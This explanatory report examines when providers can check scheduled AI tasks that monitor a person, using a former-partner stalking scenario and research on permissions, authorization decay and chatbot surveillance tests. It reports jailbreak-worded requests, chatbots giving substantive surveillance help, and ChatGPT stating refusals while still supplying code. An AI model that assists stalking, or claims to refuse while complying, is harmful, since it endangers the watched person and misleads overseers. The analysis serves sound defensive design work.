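# Safety checks on scheduled AI tasks that watch a person: at creation, at each run and at each alert

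## What is a scheduled AI task, and when can it be checked?

A scheduled task is an instruction that an AI assistant stores and carries out later, once or repeatedly, at set times or when an event occurs. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all offer some version of this. People use scheduled tasks for reminders, news digests, summaries of unread email and delivery updates. Each execution is a run, and an alert is a message the assistant sends during a run because it found something to report.

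Some scheduled tasks collect information about a person. For example, suppose Sam asks an assistant to look at Dana's public profiles every morning and report anything new. Sam is the user and can change or stop the task. Nobody has asked Dana, the watched person, for permission, and Dana isn't notified of each run. Sam and Dana used to be a couple, but Sam doesn't mention this in the instruction. A fan, a recruiter or an old friend could give the same instruction.

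The provider, the company that operates the assistant, can assess the task for misuse when Sam sets it up, and again at later runs or before an alert goes out. How much each check can achieve depends on how the tasks work.

### The parts of a scheduled task

The core of a task is stored text. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's agent for work across files and apps, says that Claude saves the user's prompt as the task's instructions and carries them out at the chosen interval. Each run is a separate session, so anything else Sam told the assistant on the first day affects later runs only if it was saved in the instructions or the product passes it along in some other way.

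A run starts at a set time or in response to an event. OpenAI's help page *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes both kinds of trigger, and the events include a new Gmail message, a new message in a Slack channel and activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. Google's agent Gemini Spark also has time-based schedules and Gmail monitors. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* adds "topic monitors", which follow news, finance, sports or local events and start a task when something relevant happens. Mistral's version, still in preview, starts tasks only at set times, which is all Sam's task needs.

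A run gets information through tools such as web search, a browser and the user's connected accounts. In ChatGPT, connected apps can read data or take actions within the permissions that the user or a workplace administrator has granted. When Gemini Spark works through the user's own Chrome browser, it can access the sites where the user has signed in. What a task can access therefore depends on the user's accounts as well as the wording of the instruction.

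Many tasks also keep information from one run to the next. OpenAI's "monitoring tasks" check for changes and notify the user of relevant updates. They can use information from previous runs and stop when they meet a defined end condition. In OpenAI's example, a user asks to hear when a package arrives, and ChatGPT turns the request into an hourly check of the user's Gmail. That task has a natural end when the package is delivered. Sam's request for "anything new" also depends on earlier results, since the assistant has to know what was there yesterday, but it has no end condition.

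The last part is the notification, which ChatGPT can send to a phone, by email or both. A run can finish without sending one. OpenAI warns users that a completed task can count against their usage allowance even when it posts no update, because the model still runs in the background. If Dana posts nothing for two weeks, Sam may receive no alerts even though the assistant has visited Dana's profiles fourteen times.

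OpenAI limits how many tasks a user can have active and how often they run:

- **Active tasks:** 3 on the Free and Go plans, 5 on Plus, 10 on Business and Edu, and 15 on Pro and Enterprise.
- **Recurring tasks:** at most once a day on the Free plan, within a loose window such as "morning", and up to once an hour on eligible paid plans.
- **Event-triggered tasks:** up to 30 runs an hour and 720 a day, counted across all of a user's event-triggered tasks. The daily figure is simply the hourly one kept up around the clock.

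Google allows 50 active schedules in Gemini Spark, with no more than 15 tasks running at once. Such limits ration computing but do little to prevent misuse. One task that runs once a day fits within ChatGPT's free plan. A single hourly task could check Dana's profiles 8,760 times a year.

ChatGPT may also pause a task if it is inactive, if it needs the user to do something, or if the user has archived or deleted its conversation. An action that sends a message or changes data elsewhere may require approval, in which case the task waits until the user has reviewed the action and can then be resumed. None of the reasons OpenAI lists for pausing a task concerns the person the task is about.

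ChatGPT users can also share tasks. A shared link includes a snapshot of the title, instructions, schedule and original time zone, and sometimes the chosen mode or model. It leaves out the creator's name, chat history, earlier results and saved memories. A recipient who schedules the task gets a separate copy in a new conversation, which remains even if the creator later deletes the link. OpenAI could therefore assess each copy when it is created, taking the new user into account. It does not say on its help page whether it does.

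### Why repetition matters

Stalking is repeated, unwanted watching, following or contact, directed at one person, that would make a reasonable person afraid or seriously distressed. The legal offence usually requires repetition. United States federal law requires a "course of conduct", which it defines as two or more acts that show a continuity of purpose. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 requires conduct on at least two occasions when the target is a single person.

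A single search for Dana's name is over when Sam closes the page, and Sam may be curious or may want an address to return some books. The recurring task has one target and repeats by design, and its stored instruction records its continuing purpose. It also removes the small effort of repeating the search. Someone who looks a former partner up by hand has to decide to do it each morning, and on some mornings will forget or think better of it. The task runs on those mornings too. Because it reports changes, it also gives Sam a running account of Dana's life, which a single look at a profile does not.

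But repetition alone proves little. A reporter may follow a minister's public statements every day, and a small firm may want to know whenever the press mentions its founder. Those tasks also have one target and a steady purpose. Whether the attention is unwanted and frightening depends on the two people's relationship and history, which are much harder for a provider to learn than the schedule. A recurring task about a private individual is a reason to look more closely than one would at a search, but it is not yet evidence of stalking.

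### Three points at which a provider can check

When a user sets up a task, a creation check assesses whether it is acceptable. A run check repeats this assessment before or during a run. An alert check assesses a run's findings before they reach the user. The table describes what a provider could build at each point, whether or not any provider has built it.

| | Creation check | Run check | Alert check |
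|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Once, during set-up | Before or during every run | After a run finds something, before the user receives it |
| Information available | The instruction, the schedule, the tools requested and the conversation around the request | The current instruction and schedule, the number of past runs, stored results and whatever the run reads | All that the run has gathered, plus the specific finding and the draft message |
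| Is the user present? | Yes | Usually not | Usually not; the user sees the result afterwards |
| In Sam's case | One check, before any information about Dana comes in | One check every morning, about 365 a year | One check on each morning when there is something new about Dana |

The user is present at set-up, so the assistant could ask Sam who Dana is and why Sam wants to know, and Sam would have to answer, truthfully or not, before the task was created. During a run there is usually nobody to ask. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns users that they cannot monitor scheduled tasks in real time and advises them to review the output after each run. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* similarly warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. A later check could still ask the user a question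 if the task waited for the reply, as ChatGPT tasks already do when an action needs approval.

A later check does not necessarily have more information than the first. If each run starts a new session from the saved prompt, the check may not have the conversation in which Sam asked for the task, including any remark about the break-up. The provider would have to keep that context and supply it to the check.

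### Permission to use a tool is not a check for misuse

Most of the safeguards that providers document for scheduled tasks are permissions, which determine whether the assistant may send an email, change a file or open an account on the user's behalf. Permissions protect the user from an assistant that makes mistakes or that someone else has manipulated, whereas a misuse check protects other people from the user.

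OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on an earlier agent that could browse the web for its user, treats the two separately. It lists three product risks: prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads; mistakes by the agent; and harmful requests from the user. Asking the user for confirmation is one of the remedies for the first two risks, but not for the third. For harmful requests, OpenAI relied on training the model to refuse, blocking certain websites, automated and human review for abuse, and a "Watch mode" that paused the agent in sensitive settings when the user looked away. A confirmation prompt would not stop Sam, who wants to see Dana's profiles and would confirm the request.

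Permission systems also rank risks from the user's side. Anthropic divides Claude's tools into those that read and those that write, and treats write tools as riskier because they can cause undesired actions. Mistral's *Schedule tasks* advises users to keep to read-only prompts for unattended runs, and gives "summarize, brief, monitor" as examples. If an unattended task has to write, for example by sending an email, it tells users to authorise the action in advance with an "Always allow" setting. This advice is sensible for a user worried about unwanted emails, but for Dana, reading is the greater risk. Sam's task does all its harm by reading, since it sends nothing to Dana and alters none of Dana's data.

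### What providers publish about later runs

Some providers screen an assistant's actions while a task is under way. According to Anthropic, in Claude Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews each action before it happens and blocks those it judges unsafe. This review skips connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. In "Skip all approvals" mode, nothing checks the actions. OpenAI announced a similar check in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Its most advanced models review important actions that involve connected tools before they happen, with the aim of preventing unauthorised sharing of sensitive information.

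These checks happen at each run, and their stated purpose is mostly to protect the user and the user's data. Anthropic does not say whether an "unsafe" action includes one that harms a third party, and it presents the whole guide as advice on protecting oneself. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* does bar using agents to monitor or track individuals without notification or consent, but the provider still has to apply such a rule at some point.

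Google comes closest to describing a misuse check for an agent that runs on a schedule. It lists "prohibited task recognition" among Gemini Spark's safeguards, separately from requests for user confirmation. This safeguard is meant to help Gemini recognise, and not act on, certain harmful requests, including some that may violate Google's policy on prohibited uses. Google does not say whether this happens when the user creates a schedule, at each run, or both. OpenAI's and Mistral's help pages on scheduled tasks mention no misuse check. In this documentation, no provider describes a misuse check that it repeats at every run or before every alert.

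Such checks may still exist. A model trained to refuse harmful requests reads the stored instruction each time a task runs, and it might refuse on a later run what it accepted on the first. Providers also have a reason not to disclose how they detect abuse, since the details would help people avoid detection. The published test results do not settle the question. OpenAI reported that its 2025 agent correctly refused 98.5% of the privacy-invasive tasks in one evaluation, but that figure does not measure how often the agent refuses later runs of a task it once accepted.

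Without a new decision, later runs rely on a standing approval, which is the past decision to allow the task. Microsoft gives a clear example in its guidance for administrators of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software. An administrator can use a policy setting to switch off scheduled prompts for a whole organisation, but prompts that users have already scheduled continue to run until their schedule finishes, and the users can no longer manage them. The setting may have changed, because Microsoft planned to move the feature to a different policy by late August 2026, according to itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

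## What can a check at creation catch, and what does it miss?

If later runs rely on a standing approval, Dana's protection depends largely on what the provider can find out while Sam sets up the task. The provider has more information than Sam's one-sentence instruction.

### The evidence at set-up

A check at creation can catch some requests from their wording. A user who writes that his ex has blocked him and that he wants to know what she is doing has given the assistant most of the information it needs to judge the request. Sam's instruction mentions no relationship, grievance or purpose. A stated purpose would help because it limits what the user needs. Someone who wants to hear about Dana's next concert doesn't need Dana's holiday photos, but Sam's request for "anything new" covers both.

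The name may help too. Checking a senator's or a singer's public posts every day is ordinary, and checking a private individual's is less so. But the assistant may have to look Dana up to find out whether Dana is a public figure, and it would then be collecting information about Dana before deciding whether it may.

How often a task runs and which sources it reads indicate how closely it watches someone. Sam's daily check is unremarkable, since plenty of people follow a football club that often, but an hourly check on one private person, day and night, would be harder to explain. Reading public profiles is less intrusive than reading an account Dana once shared with Sam. A request for several sources at once deserves more attention than a request for just one, because together they can reveal a person's routine.

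The user's earlier conversations, where the product keeps them, may be the most informative evidence. Harrison Dupré's *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking* describes a man who talked to ChatGPT about his fiancée for months. By her account, he spent hours a day on it and fed in everything she said or did. He became violent, moved out and then harassed her online, and in one post he discussed surveilling her. If he had then asked for a daily report on her profiles, the request could have looked as innocent as Sam's, but his earlier conversations would not have looked innocent.

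To use such conversations, the provider would have to search through some of the most private things its users write, just to judge a one-line request. An assistant also may not treat these conversations as a warning. In the screenshots the man sent his fiancée, ChatGPT diagnosed her with personality disorders and claimed that she was hiding her real feelings.

### What the providers' rules forbid

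The provider has to compare this evidence with a rule, such as Anthropic's ban on using agents to track people without notification or consent. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid harassment, intimidation and attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including monitoring or profiling their private or sensitive information without authorisation.

Taken literally, Anthropic's rule prohibits Sam's task, because nobody has told Dana about it and Dana has not agreed to it. The rule would also prohibit a reporter's daily check on a minister, which few people would call surveillance. OpenAI's rule depends on whether the information is private or sensitive. Each of Dana's posts is public, but a year of daily reports on them could show where Dana now lives and with whom. To apply either rule sensibly, the provider needs facts about Sam and Dana that the instruction doesn't include.

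A company's rule can also have little effect on its assistant. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a report from Durham and Swansea universities on chatbots and violence against women and girls, examined the published documents of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. xAI prohibits stalking, harassment and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but its documents do not describe how Grok should detect and refuse requests that would assist them. Grok's highest-priority safety instructions told it to assume good intent and to refuse only when the user clearly intended to do something prohibited. Those instructions would allow Sam's request. An unnamed technology employee told McGlynn and colleagues that his company scanned what users typed for child sexual abuse material but did not scan directly for other violations.

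### How assistants respond to surveillance requests

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT through its public website, mostly in May 2026. Half were plain instructions and half were jailbreaks, worded to get around an assistant's safeguards. Each request went into a new session without a login, so ChatGPT had no earlier conversations to draw on. One person read every answer and scored it yes or no for substantive help. ChatGPT helped with 73 of the 110 requests (66.4%), including 33 of the 55 plain ones.

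Fifteen of the requests concerned automated surveillance, meaning multi-step workflows that gather data, score people and send alerts with little human review. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 8 of them (53.3%). It helped with 2 of the 7 plain requests and 6 of the 8 jailbreaks. One different answer among the seven plain requests would change the rate for that group by 14 percentage points.

That 53.3% is a share of written answers. ChatGPT described or designed surveillance systems but did not run an agent, open anyone's profile or store a task, so the figure does not measure how often it would accept a scheduled task like Sam's. The agentic requests Hussain describes also targeted journalists, activists, employees and immigrants rather than partners. A separate group of 17 requests, about profiling or locating individuals, is closer to Sam's case, and ChatGPT helped with 12 of them.

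Hussain warns that the rates describe only this set of prompts, which the study developed by trial and error on ChatGPT itself. Another weakness is that only one person scored the answers. As a partial check, two AI models scored the same answers and agreed with that person on 84.5% to 95.5% of them, depending on the model and its instructions.

Two of the study's findings matter for a creation check even if the percentages do not carry over. ChatGPT complied most often, in 11 of 12 cases, when a request combined several kinds of surveillance. Hussain concludes that it failed to recognise the added risk of combining capabilities that seem innocuous separately. Sam's task is a modest example, since it combines the ordinary functions of reading a public page, repeating a job daily and reporting changes. In four other cases, ChatGPT stated a refusal but still supplied code for a narrower version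 of the request. A provider that counts refusals would miss this, so for a scheduled task it needs to check whether the assistant stored the task, even if it replied with a refusal.

There is little research on chatbots and abuse by partners. McGlynn and colleagues reviewed more than 2,300 studies and found only 12 on chatbots and violence against women and girls. Half of these concerned a single companion chatbot, Replika, and nine used data from 2023 or earlier. The report relies on this literature, interviews, press tests and company documents, so it is better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail.

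Its explanation is that many safeguards judge one message at a time and look for clear harmful intent. Someone planning to stalk a former partner may ask first about the partner's workplace and later about their routine, without either question being unlawful or alarming. The same words can also be harmful or harmless depending on the relationship between two people, which a filter cannot reliably assess.

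One of the press tests shows how much easier explicit requests are to catch. For *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, Harrison Dupré asked Grok how a stalker would pursue an ex, and Grok produced a detailed plan. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts. The test used only a small number of prompts, and their wording made the danger obvious. Harrison Dupré points out that a real stalker is unlikely to say that he is one.

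If the user does mention the relationship, the assistant may become less careful. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reports a test in which six assistants were each given 1,600 prompts in December 2025. Every prompt asked for a short message justifying some form of digital abuse, such as monitoring a woman's location and accounts. Four assistants refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.6%.

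The researchers then wrote 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the woman. She was a wife, fiancée, girlfriend or partner in one version and a stranger or an acquaintance in the other. ChatGPT failed to refuse 4.4 times as often when she was a partner, and Claude 10.8 times as often. In the main test, Claude complied with 9.25% of prompts involving tracking and monitoring, compared with less than 2% for each other kind of abuse.

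These ratios overstate the effect on ordinary requests, because Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs from situations where the assistants already tended to fail. The pairs also covered only current partners, and the prompts asked for excuses for monitoring rather than for the monitoring itself. Still, the direction of the effect is worrying for a check that asks Sam who Dana is. The answer "my partner" should prompt more questions, but in this experiment it made two relatively strict assistants more lenient.

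Some details made the assistants stricter. ChatGPT failed to refuse 20.5% of prompts in which the woman had shown only implicit discomfort, and 9.0% of those in which she had taken defensive action, such as blocking the user or consulting a lawyer. All six assistants refused nearly everything when a short preamble stated that the request was being assessed under the European Union's directive on violence against women. A provider could add such a preamble to every creation check. But every prompt in the experiment described abuse, so the result does not show how many harmless tasks the preamble would block.

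### The case for asking at set-up

Even an imperfect check at creation has advantages over a later one, mainly because the user is there to answer questions. The assistant can therefore adjust the task on the spot or explain why it will not create it.

A refusal at set-up also comes before any harm. The assistant has not yet opened Dana's profiles, so Sam learns nothing from the attempt and the provider has no file on Dana to protect or delete. By the time of a later check, Sam may already know about Dana's new job or partner, and the provider cannot undo that.

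The provider can also put more effort into a check at creation, such as using a more capable model or sending doubtful cases to a human reviewer, because it makes this decision only once per task. The check adds little work for honest users. A recruiter, for example, can explain an interest in Dana in one sentence.

Asking users what the task is for may also make some of them reconsider. Sam might set up the task on a bad evening and drop it when asked. That seems plausible, but none of these studies measured how often it happens.

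Assistants do not always ask clarifying questions, even where the need is obvious. *After Tech Harm, Can AI Help Heal?* (Levin, 2026) reports on a University of Maryland review of 36 chatbots for survivors of domestic violence, some of which failed to ask them. And if one provider refuses, Sam could go to another, since four of the six assistants that Lyu and colleagues tested refused almost nothing. This limits what any single provider can achieve, at creation or later.

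### The same request from four users

Suppose four people type Sam's exact instruction, on the same plan and with the same tools. Only their relationship with Dana differs.

| User | The true situation | What the task would do | A narrower task that might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former partner (Sam) | Dana ended the relationship and wants no contact | Give Sam a daily account of a life Dana no longer shares with Sam | None; returning belongings takes one message |
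| Worried relative | Dana has not answered calls for two weeks | Show that Dana is active, or follow someone who has chosen to leave the family | Report any new post as a sign of life, without its contents, and stop after a fortnight |
| Journalist | Dana is a city councillor whom the journalist covers | Follow Dana's public work, plus any family news on the same profiles | Cover official accounts and public statements only |
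| Victim of abuse | Dana was violent to the user and may return to the area | Warn the user of possible danger | Alert the user only if a public post mentions a return |

A check that reads only the instruction has to treat all four alike, because the provider can't tell them apart without more information. Approving the task lets Sam watch Dana, but refusing it denies the victim a warning that could be very important.

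Asking how the user knows Dana would identify the journalist, whose interest comes from Dana's public role. The provider could confirm part of the answer by looking up whether Dana holds office. It could also ask what the user hopes to learn and when the task could stop. Those questions would help identify the relative, who needs to know only that Dana is all right, and only until Dana calls back, but Sam may struggle to name an end date.

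Consent doesn't distinguish Sam from the victim, because both would truthfully say that Dana would object to the task. They differ in who has reason to fear whom. The assistant could ask whether the user or Dana has told the other to stay away, or has gone to the police or a court. If Dana has told the user to stay away, the provider should refuse. If the user has told Dana to stay away, the task may be a reasonable precaution, though a specialist support service could probably offer better protection than a daily summary.

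All of these answers can be lies. Sam can claim to be Dana's cousin, a reporter or the injured party, and the assistant has little way to check. A user can also give a false answer that he believes. The man who spent months discussing his fiancée with ChatGPT later posted videos accusing her of abusing him. If an assistant had asked him who was afraid of whom, he might have sincerely described himself as the victim. Even a user who truthfully says he is a relative or a reporter can be dangerous. The relative may be a parent whose adult child has fled the family, and the reporter may want to watch an ex.

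The provider also can't solve the problem by trusting anyone who claims to be a victim. *86% ответов ИИ-чат-ботов на вопросы о преследовании и цифровом насилии оказались небезопасными* (2026), published on the technology site ixbt.com, describes a New York University test that included two chatbots designed for survivors of abuse. Those two complied with about two thirds of the requests that the researchers had written from an abuser's side. Emma Pickering of Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told McGlynn and colleagues that advice on what a stalker might do helps a frightened person prepare but can also serve as tips for the stalker.

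The provider could require users to prove their reason for the task, but this is easiest for the people who need the task least. A journalist may have a work account or published articles to show, while a relative has no way to document a worry. Some abuse victims have a court order, but others have never reported the abuse. Asking victims to upload evidence would also mean giving an AI company some of their most sensitive papers.

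Unverified answers are still useful if the provider builds the task around them. If Sam claims to be a journalist, the assistant can limit the task to Dana's official accounts, and if Dana has none, a false claim gains Sam nothing. If Sam claims to be a worried cousin, the task can report signs of life for two weeks and then stop. Later checks can also compare Sam's answers with what the task is doing, or with circumstances that have since changed, but only if the provider stores the answers with the task.

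## Why can an acceptable task become unacceptable later?

Suppose Sam had given the same instruction a year earlier, when Sam and Dana were a couple. Dana knew about the morning report and didn't mind it. If the assistant had asked who Dana was, Sam would have answered truthfully, and the assistant could reasonably have created the task. Then Dana ended the relationship. The task kept running every morning, reporting on someone who no longer wanted Sam's attention.

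In this version of the story, the creation check was correct, but the provider kept relying on its result after the facts behind it had changed. Computer security researchers have studied this problem for half a century, because any system that grants permission for later use needs a rule for how long that permission lasts.

### Permissions that a computer remembers

In their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. A computer could save time by remembering that a user may open a file, but Saltzer and Schroeder tell designers to be sceptical of such shortcuts. If someone's authority changes, the system must update the remembered answer.

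They also saw that it is awkward to withdraw a permission while someone is using it. A file's owner may realise that it contains sensitive data and revoke another user's access while that user has the file open. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting off access immediately may severely disrupt their work.

A standing approval is a remembered answer of this kind. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and a standing approval for a daily weather report does no harm, even though it departs from complete mediation. For a task that watches a person, the provider should either decide again at each run or update its stored decision whenever the facts change.

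Both are feasible in a file system, because the computer keeps the list of who may open each file. But no such list records that Dana has left Sam. If the provider repeated the creation check every morning with the same instruction and stored answers, it would probably approve the task each time. Complete mediation is a rule about when to check, but the check also needs current facts.

Programmers call the underlying error a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition, assumes it still holds, and acts after it has changed. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this flaw in AI agents. They took the 66 tasks with at least two steps from an existing test suite in which an agent handles banking, travel, messages and office work. In 56 of them, a later step relied on something that could have changed since an earlier step read it, such as an inbox or a calendar.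 They identified these possible flaws by reading through the correct sequence of steps for each task, not from failures that had happened.

In the messaging tasks, the gap between the two steps averaged 1.7 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong cut it to 0.07 seconds by fusing the steps into a single operation. Fusion can't close the year-long gap in Sam's task, because people schedule tasks so that they happen later. The nearest equivalent is a new check immediately before each run. Lilienthal and Hong worry mainly about someone who tampers with a file or a message during the gap, but Sam's task became unacceptable without any attacker, just because Dana's mind changed.

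Lilienthal and Hong also built an automated detector that assessed pairs of steps from the descriptions of the tools involved. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the test suite and 14% of those the agent planned itself. They attribute the low rates to missing context, since their hand labelling had also taken into account the user's request and the agent's plan. A fresh check that covered only the tools in Sam's task would find a web browser and a notification, the same tools it would find in a football fan's task.

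### Permissions that depend on current facts

In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu (2004) point out that traditional access control makes its decision before access begins and then lets the access continue without further checks. They propose usage control, in which a system can check a permission before use, during use or both, and can stop the use partway through.

The test can take several things into account. "Authorizations" compare attributes of the user and the object, such as a user's role or a document's security label. "Obligations" are actions that the user has to perform, such as accepting a licence. "Conditions" are facts about the surroundings, such as the time of day. Attributes can also change through use, as when each purchase reduces a customer's prepaid credit. For a permission that depends on attributes during use, Park and Sandhu write the stopping rule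 as:

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the user, o is the object and r is the right to use the object in a certain way. ATT stands for the current attributes of each, and onA is the ongoing test. If the attributes fail the test, the system stops the use. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, the system regularly checks a list of revoked identity certificates, and a user whose certificate is on it loses access at once.

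In Sam's task, s is Sam, o is Dana's set of public profiles and r is the right to a daily report. The ongoing test might require that Dana has not blocked Sam and that no court has ordered Sam to stay away. An obligation might require Sam to restate the task's purpose from time to time. Under these rules, the approval would last only while these conditions were met.

However, the model needs accurate facts. Park and Sandhu say that attributes must be up to date and come from a trusted source, but they leave that to whoever builds the system. An online bookshop knows how much credit a customer has left, but an AI provider has no trusted source for whether two people are still a couple, and it may never even learn of a court order.

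Park and Sandhu call a person in Dana's position the "identifiee", meaning the person the data is about, such as the patient in a medical record. They distinguish the identifiee from the consumer, who uses the data, and the provider, who supplies it. The identifiee has certain rights over the data, and ideally all three parties would take part in the decision. But Park and Sandhu's core model covers only the consumer's use. Its rules could stop Sam's task when an attribute changes, but they give Dana no way to ask for that.

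### Authorization decay in AI agents

AI agents have revived these questions because they can work on one job for weeks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses the term "authorization decay" for authority that was once valid but has since become stale, excessive or ambiguous. This can happen when the agent finishes the task, the user changes the instructions, or the data becomes more sensitive.

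An expiry date solves only part of the problem, because a permission's purpose can end before the permission expires. Surapani and colleagues note that an action may be valid as a task's first step and invalid as its fiftieth. Sam's task reaches its fiftieth run in about seven weeks. The researchers want systems to track when the user approved the task, when the system last checked its policy, how many times the task has run and whether anyone has revoked it.

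They also warn that frequent approval requests tire users, who then grant broad permissions that the system remembers. This is a real problem for honest users, but the warning only applies if the user is the right person to ask. Sam is not, because Sam would approve Sam's own task every morning.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, reports that stored permissions can outlast the user's consent and that most systems cannot detect this. For coding agents, *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes ending a temporary permission when the part of the job that justified it ends. In its example, an agent gets access to an extra file for one step and loses that access afterwards, but keeps access to the files it needs for the rest of the work.

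The same idea works for some tasks that watch a person. The worried relative's task could end when Dana calls back, and the journalist's could end when Dana leaves the city council. But Sam asked for "anything new" and gave no purpose, so the provider has no event to wait for.

### A worked model of Sam's permission

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when an old permission should survive a change, which they call the problem of "authorization continuity". Their model separates how much an agent may do from whether its permission still stands. A grant fixes three things at the start:

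- **An effect ceiling, B:** everything the agent may ever do under this grant.
- **An initial active authority:** the part of B that the agent may use at first.
- **A transition envelope:** a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

As the work goes on, the system may propose a different active authority. A monitor outside the agent's control then limits the proposal to what the ceiling allows:

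P = P′ ∩ B

P′ is the proposed authority, P is the authority the agent receives, and ∩ is the overlap between two sets. The active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only if the evidence named in the grant is present. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling.

The monitor also records the changes it observes. If a change is not on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the agent's next action, even if that action would be within the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the agent's effects cannot exceed the ceiling, however the agent changes, as long as the monitor handles every relevant action and each request covers everything the action will do.

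Suppose the provider writes such a grant for Sam's task while Sam and Dana are together. The grant's ceiling lets the assistant read Dana's public posts on two named sites and send Sam one report a day, but at first the assistant may read only one of the sites. The grant remains valid if Dana publishes new posts, if the AI model is updated, or if the second site is added after Sam gives a reason. Any other change suspends the task.

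| Event | Is the change on the list? | Would the next run stay within the ceiling? | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider updates the AI model | Yes | Yes | Lets the task continue |
| Sam asks for the second site and explains why | Yes | Yes | Allows both sites |
| Sam asks for posts by Dana's friends as well | No | No | Refuses the extra source, which would need a new grant |
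| Dana ends the relationship | No | Yes | Suspends the task, if it learns of the break-up |
| A court orders Sam to stay away from Dana | No | Yes | Suspends the task, if it learns of the order |

After the break-up or the court order, the assistant would still read the same posts on the same sites, so a ceiling alone would not stop it, and only the list of permitted changes would. Zhang and Zhang similarly point out that when a coding agent moves from testing a program to publishing it, the consequences change even though the model, tools and configuration stay the same.

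The condition "if it learns of the break-up" is a serious limitation. In the model, a grant remains valid as long as every change the monitor has observed is on the list. If nobody tells the monitor that Dana has left, the grant remains valid and the reports continue.

The changes that Zhang and Zhang discuss also come from the agent's side: changes to its instructions or memory, its tools, its helpers, the phase of the task, the material it trusts and the safeguards around it. They do not include a change between the user and another person, so the provider would have to add that. The provider would also have to set the ceiling, as in the example above, because in the original model the user sets it, and Sam could set it as high as Sam liked.

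The ceiling also does not limit what Sam can learn by combining a year of permitted posts. Surapani and colleagues describe the same problem in an assistant that combines a user's calendar, location, email and contacts, and so infers relationships that no single source disclosed. Zhang and Zhang exclude this kind of information flow from their scope.

Their model is formal, and they have not tested how often permissions go stale in practice or how much trouble the list would cause. They suggest measuring how often harmless changes suspend a task and how often users have to approve it again. An empty list would let the grant last forever, while a list that covered every change would catch all the changes that matter but also interrupt many harmless tasks.

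### Whom these safeguards protect

Most of this research assumes that the owner of a permission needs protection from an agent or intruder that misuses it. If a use of the permission is questionable, the system can ask the owner. In Sam's case, the owner is the possible source of harm, and the person at risk has no account, isn't asked and may not know the task exists.

Dana published the posts, so in terms of file permissions Sam is authorized to read them, as everyone is. But Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines privacy as a person's ability to decide whether, when and to whom personal information is released. Dana decided that anyone could read a post about a concert, but not that a former partner should receive a daily record of everything Dana posts.

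Surapani and colleagues place "data subjects" alongside users at the top of their hierarchy of authority, and they want those people to be able to contest what an agent has done. Being able to contest it would help Dana only if Dana found out about the task.

### What changes in a stalking case

To build the list of changes for a task like Sam's, a provider would need to know what can go wrong. The table sorts the possible changes by where they happen. Its third column concerns the stored instruction and schedule, the main things a creation check examines.

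| What changes | Examples | Does the stored task change? | Who is likely to know first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship | Dana ends it, blocks Sam or moves away | No | Dana, and usually Sam |
| The law | A court issues, amends or ends an order | No | The court and the people involved |
| The user | Sam makes threats or becomes fixated on Dana | No | Sam, Dana or people close to them |
| The task | Sam edits it, adds sources or makes it run more often | Yes | The provider |
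| The findings | A run turns up Dana's new address | No | The assistant, during the run |

Only Sam's own edits change the stored task, so a provider that reread the instruction after any of the other changes would find the same words it had already approved.

#### The relationship

A couple's separation is the most obvious change, and research links it to stalking and serious violence. *Police-Identified Psychological Distress, Substance Use, and Physical Violence* used police information about men who had stalked a female partner or former partner. In 98% of the incidents the relationship had ended, and a third of the stalkers had been physically violent.

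The 98% covers only people who came to police attention for stalking, so it does not mean that most people stalk a partner who leaves them. Police may also be less likely to treat monitoring as stalking while a couple is still together, which would raise the figure.

A population survey found a somewhat lower rate of violence. In *Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania*, Jarutienė, Laurinaitytė and colleagues (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,517 adults online. Of these, 265 said they had been stalked at least once, 102 of them by a current or former partner. Of those 102, 21 (about one in five) reported physical violence as part of the stalking. The rate may be lower because the police hear mostly about the worse cases, but 21 people are too few for a precise estimate.

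Jarutienė and colleagues also compared stalking by partners and by others. People stalked by a partner were more likely to report that the stalker checked their text messages, threatened suicide, became aggressive on seeing them out with other people, or was physically or sexually violent. A provider therefore has reason to treat a former partner's task more carefully than a stranger's. But in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, two of the stricter assistants became more lenient when a prompt described the woman as a partner.

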